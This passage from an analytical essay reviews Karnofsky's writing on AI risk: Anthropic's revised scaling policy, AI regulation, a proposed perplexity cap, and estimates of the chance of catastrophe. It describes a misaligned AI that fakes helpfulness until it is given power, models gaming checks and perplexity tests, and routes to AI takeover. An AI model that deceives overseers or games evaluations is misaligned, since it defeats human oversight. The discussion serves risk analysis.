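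The old policy was close to B's position in Karnofsky's catastrophe story, that a company should be confident the risk is low before it continues. Karnofsky still wants a standard like this for the whole industry, backed by regulation. But he no longer wants a company to commit to it alone because he thinks, much as A does, that competitors would race ahead. This fits his concern about inaction risk in the minefield post, but it also means B would lose the argument at Anthropic unless B could show that a pause would achieve something.

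The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public, nonbinding list of safety goals, along with reports every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own and cost about the same. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

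### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another thought people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that his writing on these commitments had generally discussed escape clauses and had always aimed at regulation. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what.

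The written record partly supports each side. Williams and Freund found that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. So the commitment was always conditional, and became more so. But *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 announcement of the second version, still describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Readers could reasonably have taken this as a firm promise, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression.

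Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour, and they valued the new risk reports. But they worried that other companies would weaken their promises without also becoming more open. They also noted that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

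*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

The policy did influence the company while it lasted. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's security team said it couldn't meet the new requirements without more staff, and got the staff. He also credits the policy with much stronger defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, because a company that can meet a goal only by stopping will look for a way to avoid meeting it.

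Karnofsky's experience with animal welfare supports this. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy persuaded many food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and he thought perhaps half or more of the promises had held. The change was fairly cheap, and protesters came back when a company failed to deliver. An AI company that paused, however, could lose its place among the leaders, and it can rewrite its promise before anyone catches it breaking the old one, as Google and Anthropic both did. Public promises therefore seem useful for getting companies to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but they are weak protection when a company is deciding whether to deploy a powerful system that might be dangerous, which is the decision that worried Karnofsky most.

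### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using safety as a brand, lobbying for self-serving regulation and having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The share sale raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

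Anthropic announced the February change publicly and Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" is inaccurate. The criticism of the company's incentives is stronger. In the minefield post, Karnofsky himself warned that shareholders could sue an ordinary company for holding back a dangerous but profitable system. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more freedom to consider other interests, but holding back such a system would now disappoint many more shareholders.

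Karnofsky defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy and give governments evidence about the risks. If it withdrew, he thinks, less careful companies would take its investors and many of its staff. This argument is plausible, but it would justify staying at almost any level of risk unless the company also had a point at which it would stop. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he personally would stop if an AI capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could accomplish.

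The signatories don't agree on an alternative either. They include Nate Soares, who thinks AI that can do important research is dangerous by default. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Beff Jezos of e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Signatories can all think Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree completely about whether it should slow down.

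### How far the law has gone

Karnofsky hoped that companies' promises would lead to regulation, and several American states have now turned company safety policies into legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

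These laws don't require a particular level of safety. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the RAISE Act as drafted required a company to publish a plan and act reasonably, but didn't impose any particular precaution. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, which discourages it from breaking its promises. But the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons, and the threat of a fine may lead it to promise less. Anthropic already has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so regulators may be unable to enforce its more ambitious goals.

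SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that lawmakers had in mind.

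Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits match the monitoring part of Karnofsky's route. They also address the pressure he described at Anthropic, since a company with a lot to lose shouldn't be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic has argued that there are no well-established organisations to do wider reviews, and the law gives people a reason to create some. But the audits don't start until 2028, and auditors will still lack a reliable test of whether a model is safe.

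OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a single national rule that would write the ideas in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would serve the goal of treating all American developers alike. But states could no longer go further than federal law, as Illinois went further than California, so any improvement would depend on Congress.

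The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, details how frontier developers should comply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines binds companies or courts, but the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code. This arrangement is an intermediate stage between promises and law. Its details aren't binding, and it has little power over a developer that doesn't offer its models in Europe.

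Most of these rules also depend on what companies disclose. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that voluntary reports had not been enough. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Internal use matters in Karnofsky's story because a company could lose control of a system it had never released.

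### Government action without a published standard

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice, although the order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

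This resembles the last step of Karnofsky's route, in which a government stops a project it considers dangerous. It showed that the US government can take a leading model off the market very quickly, which many people would have doubted in 2022. But the government skipped the earlier steps. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

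A company can't invest in meeting a standard if the standard is secret. It may do better to invest in good relations with officials, and a less careful company could be better at that. Secret rules therefore lose the main benefit of the Clean Air Act approach, because no developer can be confident that its competitors face the same costs.

International agreement is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement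 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

These talks correspond to the treaty step. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding like the one that leads to war in Barak's scenario, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. To set limits, they would need a written standard and a way to check compliance, and neither country has a national standard of this kind to start from.

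### A proposal to limit capability

Some leading companies have started to discuss limits among themselves. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and show that their safeguards work before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

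*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits they call for could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

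The limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

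Such a measure would help with a problem that undermined Anthropic's thresholds, because a perplexity figure is less open to dispute than a judgment about whether a model could help build a weapon. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before a model has done anything dangerous. If companies could see each other's figures, they would have the openness that Fudenberg and Koh found helpful for restraint.

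Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Gaming would be especially easy under an upper limit on capability, because a company would want its model to score badly. The company could double the measured perplexity by halving the probability that the model gives to every correct word and spreading the remainder over wrong ones, then undo the change after the test. Inspectors could catch a trick this crude, but only if they had access to the model itself.

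Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. This can make a model much better at finishing a long project without making it much better at predicting text. For Karnofsky's posts, this may be the most serious objection, because he and Cotra expected trial-and-error training to produce dangerous aims. A limit on prediction alone could slow the safer part of training without restricting the riskier part.

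The proposal also tests Karnofsky's claim, made to 80,000 Hours in 2025, that too many developers don't want to slow down for AI development to be mainly a coordination problem. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since all supported slowing down, so more of the leading developers may be willing than he thought. But a deal between them would still need to satisfy antitrust law, and it wouldn't bind anyone who stayed out. If Chinese developers didn't join, an American limit might hold back the world's most capable AI for only about seven months, until they caught up.

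## Whether the world could avoid catastrophe by luck

The plans described so far depend on people doing difficult things well. Magma has to be careful and some way ahead of its competitors, companies have to keep promises that cost them money, and governments have to enforce rules that nobody has written yet. In *Success without dignity* (March 2023), Karnofsky argues that a world where most of this doesn't happen might still avoid an AI takeover, largely through luck.

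### The pessimism Karnofsky was answering

The title "Success without dignity" is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who announced on April Fools' Day 2022 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy called "death with dignity". The name was partly a joke, but he was serious about humanity's prospects. He thought people weren't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since he considered survival almost impossible, he suggested working towards a less embarrassing extinction, in which somebody had at least tried to detect the danger and warned the company responsible.

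Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A project that doubles the odds adds one unit of dignity. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but it raises a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%, and it takes ten doublings to get from 0.1% to about 50%. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore expect even excellent work to make almost no visible difference to the chance of survival, and counting units of dignity gives them a reason to do the work anyway.

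*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. (In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game.) The post objects to the attitude of dying with dignity, which its author finds demotivating and depressing, but acknowledges that other people may react differently. Karnofsky disagrees more fundamentally, because he thinks the odds of survival are much better than Yudkowsky does.

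Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, assuming that the groups working on existential risk from misaligned AI saw essentially no growth in size or influence after March 2023 and made no very surprising discoveries. Companies would still do some safety work, since they want reliable products and don't want lawsuits. The estimate doesn't cover other dangers, such as people misusing AI.

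He thought the burden of proof was on the pessimists. A takeover is a fairly specific event, and nothing about a low-effort world makes it certain, but this only shows that the chance of avoiding one is above zero. One reader argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have hardly ever shown much foresight about the long-term effects. The reader gave social media as an example and thought this pattern supported at least moderate pessimism.

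Karnofsky expected society to handle AI badly too, but he thought most successful human efforts look like a mess up close. His examples included the eradication of smallpox and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He pointed out that a bed net full of holes may still keep someone from getting malaria. These examples all come from a world that survived, though, so they could not have included a failure that ended civilisation.

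### Four things that make training more or less dangerous

Karnofsky divides the problem into two stages. First, somebody has to build AI that is roughly as capable as a person and reasonably safe. Then the world has to avoid deploying less safe AI. He thought training a model to predict text and then refining it with human feedback would probably produce dangerous AI by default, but that this depended on four things nobody could predict well.

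One factor is how accurate the feedback is, since mistaken feedback can reward deception. Karnofsky thought that companies had ordinary commercial reasons to make feedback more accurate, and that a moderate investment might improve it a lot.

Another factor is how naturally a system comes to behave as its developers intended. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing already has the concept of doing what a supervisor is hoping for. It also has the concept of fooling the supervisor, but that may be hard to get away with if the company carries out even basic audits, and it may conflict with other habits the model has learned. A small amount of feedback might then be enough to get the model to do what the supervisor is hoping for.

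A reader doubted that this would hold for very capable AI. Such a system might be unsure whether reward comes from doing what the supervisor hopes or from producing whatever signal counts as reward, and it might test the second theory even if it thought the first far more likely. Suppose it gives the second theory a 1% chance, and would gain 1,000 times as much if that theory were right as it would lose by trying it. The expected gain from the test is then about ten times the loss. This reasoning applies only to a system that cares about reward and plans far ahead, and it isn't clear that training would produce one.

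Karnofsky also thought that training AI systems by having people approve each step of their work was noticeably less dangerous than training them only on final outcomes. But he expected training on outcomes to be more powerful, and so to play a large part in building the best systems.

Finally, it is uncertain whether capable AI would tend to form ambitious goals and pursue them as far as it can. Soares thought it would. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident of this after much more thought, but he doubted that anyone was in a position to be certain.

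By 2025 Karnofsky was putting more weight on this last point. He told 80,000 Hours that people often confuse an AI that cares more about fun and less about health than its developers wanted with one that is scheming to take over the world. Only the second is an obvious route to takeover. People aren't aligned with the greater good either, and many would rule the world if they could, but most settle for getting along with others and following the rules. He thought roughly human-level AI might do the same.

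The comparison with people is incomplete because AI, unlike a person, can be copied. Karnofsky argued in his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than humans to defeat them, because there could be so many copies. Human-level AI could therefore still be strong enough to take over. His lucky outcome also requires the copies to be bad at coordinating against people, or to have no wish to coordinate against them.

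### How the rest of the world might become safer

If the first stage goes well, a company has a workforce of AI systems it can copy. As a made-up example, a million copies working at human speed for three months would do 250,000 person-years of work. They could study how to align more powerful systems and how to tell when a system is dangerous. Other copies could be making AI more powerful at the same time, perhaps with more funding. But Karnofsky thought safety research might not have to keep up for long, because a single big success could be enough. He described three ways this might happen.

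The first is an easy, inexpensive method of alignment that keeps working as AI becomes more capable. Even companies that don't worry much about takeover might use such a method.

The second is a decisive demonstration of danger. AI systems could help produce the evidence and persuade governments to act on it, which might lead to standards and monitoring strict enough to stop dangerous projects. Karnofsky later described a strategy for a misaligned AI that would prevent such a demonstration. The AI could be as helpful and honest as possible and wait for people to put it in charge of more and more. Researchers might see signs of deception in its internal state, but they would probably have nothing convincing to show a government. The incidents of 2026 got a lot of attention because the models misbehaved, which an AI following this strategy would avoid doing while it waited.

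The third is some other decisive change, such as AI becoming so good at finding and fixing security flaws that defenders gain the advantage over attackers and can contain even extremely capable AI systems. The cyber tests of 2026 didn't show whether this is happening.

After any of these, safe systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help people keep it that way. Karnofsky thought some danger would remain, but that people should be optimistic by default from that point.

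Rob Wiblin thought success was unlikely, because the world would have to get past misaligned AI, misuse, power grabs and whatever AI invents, one after another. Karnofsky answered that these risks are connected, because if people get useful work out of human-level AI, it can help with all the later problems. The weakness of this answer is that people would be relying on systems they don't fully trust to make AI trustworthy. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that in some ways he hated the idea, because it puts the problem off until everything is moving very fast, but he thought it could work.

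### Three objections at 40% each

Karnofsky considered the three most common arguments that his picture is hopeless:

- AI might become so powerful so quickly that nobody has safe human-level systems to help with the harder problem.
- Even human-level AI might be very hard to build without ambitious, unintended aims.
- A few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them.

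He thought each of the three was plausible but less than 50% likely. That is a weak defence, because the world has to escape all three. If each is 40% likely, they are independent, and any one is enough to cause catastrophe, the chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is 12.5%, just above the 10% he claimed as a minimum. Adding a 25% chance of a takeover for some other reason would lower it to about 9%.

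The answer depends heavily on the other two assumptions. In this table each objection is always 40% likely overall:

| How the objections are related | Does each one guarantee doom? | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | 22% |
| Independent | No, it causes doom three times in four | 34% |
| Partly correlated | Yes | 38% |
| Partly correlated | No, it causes doom three times in four | 45% |
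| All true together or all false together | Yes | 60% |
| At least one is always true | Yes | 0% |

For the partly correlated rows, half of all possible worlds are hard, with each objection 70% likely, and half are easy, with each 10% likely. Correlation helps because the objections tend to occur in the same worlds, which leaves more worlds with none. The last row is possible because three 40% chances add up to more than 100%, so the objections could cover every case if they rarely overlapped.

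Some positive correlation between the objections seems likely, because a sudden jump in capability would give developers less time to notice bad aims and defenders less time to prepare. The third objection differs in that it already assumes most systems are safe. If its 40% is the chance that it holds given that the first two do not, that figure already includes any correlation with them.

The objections probably don't guarantee doom either. Even after a sudden jump in capability, the first very powerful system might happen to behave well. So 22% is probably too low for the chance of escaping these three dangers, but the calculation leaves out all other dangers, so it can't support a precise figure. It does show that someone can consider each argument for doom unlikely and still think doom is the most likely outcome.

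### The odds on record

Estimates of this kind are judgments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, though people in the industry often give their best guess, which they call p(doom). The main estimates connected with Karnofsky's posts answer somewhat different questions:

| Who | Chance of a good outcome | What the estimate assumes |
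|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, August 2022 | Nobody should be confident that it is below 10% or above 90% | The Magma scenario |
| Lifland | 25% (10–50%) | The Magma scenario |
| Siegmann | 56% (42–78%) | The Magma scenario |
| Karnofsky, March 2023 | More than 10% | Hardly any growth in safety efforts |
| Karnofsky, July 2025 | "Probably" a happy ending | People handle AI very badly |

Karnofsky's first two entries are about avoiding an AI takeover, while Lifland and Siegmann estimated the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. A takeover might not be an existential catastrophe, since Karnofsky thinks AI that took over might leave people alive and comfortable because doing so would take so small a share of its resources. The ranges in brackets are Lifland's and Siegmann's 90% confidence intervals for what their own estimates would be after a few months of full-time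 thought.

Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI whose values were good enough for it to have full control of the future. He gave four routes to such an AI a combined 25% chance: 10% for an unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5% each for a theory of how intelligent agents work, a makeshift method that turns out to be good enough, and tools that find an AI's goals inside it and replace them. He added that he might be significantly more pessimistic about a company with less time or less caution than Magma.

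For simplicity, Siegmann assumed that success only required AI to do what its developers intended, and gave this a 10–60% chance of happening by default. If it didn't, Magma had a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants. It would have a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem with them and a 10% chance without them. Taking the middle of each range, Magma fixes the problem 40% of the time (half of 70% plus half of 10%). The overall chance of success is then 35% plus 40% of the remaining 65%, or 61%, which is close to the 56% from Siegmann's fuller model.

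So Siegmann and Lifland disagree partly about what success requires. Siegmann would count AI that reliably follows instructions as a success, while Lifland would consider most of the problem unsolved. Karnofsky's view falls between theirs. In his lucky world, obedient human-level AI is a big step forward, but something is still needed to make more powerful AI safe.

Karnofsky has become more hopeful about the outcome since 2023 and less impressed by how people are handling AI. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity's handling of it was close to 0 out of 10. The programme's hosts summarised his view as roughly even odds that things go well even if people stay reckless. His own words, that people will "probably get a happy ending", suggest slightly better odds. His financial stake in Anthropic also makes optimism convenient for him.

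His main reason was that AI hadn't passed quickly through the human range of ability. Some earlier writers had expected it to go from the level of an unintelligent person to that of Einstein almost at once. Karnofsky thought AI had clearly passed the lower level with GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers had since had about two and a half years to study systems that were interesting but too weak to take over. They have now had well over a year more. This period may end soon, since OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

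### Would more effort change the odds?

Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much difference people's efforts make. They wanted to know what doubling the effort would achieve, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the talent working on AI risk. Lifland thought this loss would reduce the chance of success by a relative 3% (with a range of 0.5–10%), and Siegmann thought 0.4% (0.1–2%). Lifland's estimate of the chance of success would fall from 25% to about 24.3%, and Siegmann's from 56% to about 55.8%.

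These effects are small because, in Lifland's view, success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which people can't control. This view supports Karnofsky's belief that luck could decide the outcome. It is harder to reconcile with his belief that extra work is especially valuable now because things could go many different ways, since an outcome can be very uncertain and still be hard to influence.

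However, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can still matter a lot. In a world of about eight billion people, a reduction of three quarters of a percentage point would save 60 million lives in expectation. Karnofsky's claim that every little bit helps is compatible with effects this small, unless it is taken to mean that any one bit is likely to be decisive.

The disagreement about what to do is mostly with people who think only a miracle can save the world. They have reason to ignore modest improvements and put all their effort into buying time or finding brilliant new ideas. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that if the world has some chance of being fine anyway, people should avoid wild gambles unless the expected benefit is high. On that view, making an AI harder to steal is worthwhile even if a determined spy could still steal it. He also suspected that some researchers favoured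 the miracle view because it excused them from dealing with regulators and public opinion. Some of them may have that motive, but it isn't evidence about the odds of catastrophe.

### Reinforcement learning since 2023

In March 2023, Karnofsky took some comfort from how companies trained their best models. The models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning afterwards, so they picked up many human concepts and had few chances to be rewarded for deceiving a judge. Training on the outcomes of long tasks was still unwieldy. He guessed that the situation would get worse as companies trained more on outcomes.

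AI companies did come to rely more on reinforcement learning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar method. It rewarded a model called R1-Zero mainly for getting the right final answer to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, regardless of the reasoning it used. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. By July 2025, xAI was describing its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the same scale as the initial training.

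That month, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had expected companies to train AI in a more dangerous way, by giving it a long time to do something very open-ended, such as making money, and rewarding it according to the result. They had instead used fairly short tasks with clear results, mostly in programming, and had got further that way than he expected. A model might learn from such tasks to fake success, but it wouldn't learn that gathering money and power helps.

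He contrasted this with human evolution, which he called close to the most power-seeking training process imaginable. People in effect had about 80 years to reach a goal by any means, so they could spend the first 30 accumulating power. Yet evolution made people only partly power-seeking. Training an AI on programming tasks is more like a software engineer's career, which may teach cheating and office politics but probably not a desire to control the world.

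The change still removes much of what reassured Karnofsky in 2023. Rewards now depend more on outcomes, and models have had many more chances to find that cheating works. Automatic checks can be more accurate than human judges, but models exploit loopholes in the checks, as the OpenAI experiment on hidden cheating showed. More reinforcement learning also gives training more opportunity to override what the model absorbed from human writing. Of the four items on his list, only the one about ambitious goals still looks about as favourable as it did, and that now depends on training tasks staying short and narrow.

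Companies publish little about the length of their training tasks, so it is hard to tell whether they now train on long ones. By late 2026, models were able to work alone for much longer than before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to AISI's simulated network took more than five hours. A model might learn to work for that long from shorter tasks, so the result doesn't prove that companies train on long ones. But in December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan warned that a limit on prediction would push companies towards even more reinforcement learning.

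A narrow task can also be harmful. Breaking into a network, for example, requires collecting passwords, gaining control of more machines and avoiding discovery. If companies reward models for exercises like this, the models will learn on a small scale that gaining access and hiding it leads to success, which is much closer to what Karnofsky hoped they would not learn.

Karnofsky also pointed out an odd consequence of his argument. The sooner companies reach AI that can automate research, the less open-ended training they will have needed, and the less likely that AI is to seek power. His posts otherwise mostly favour having more time. He accepted that companies might turn to open-ended training later, once they had many automated researchers and wanted AI to be good at everything. He hoped that some of those researchers would by then be working out how to do it safely.
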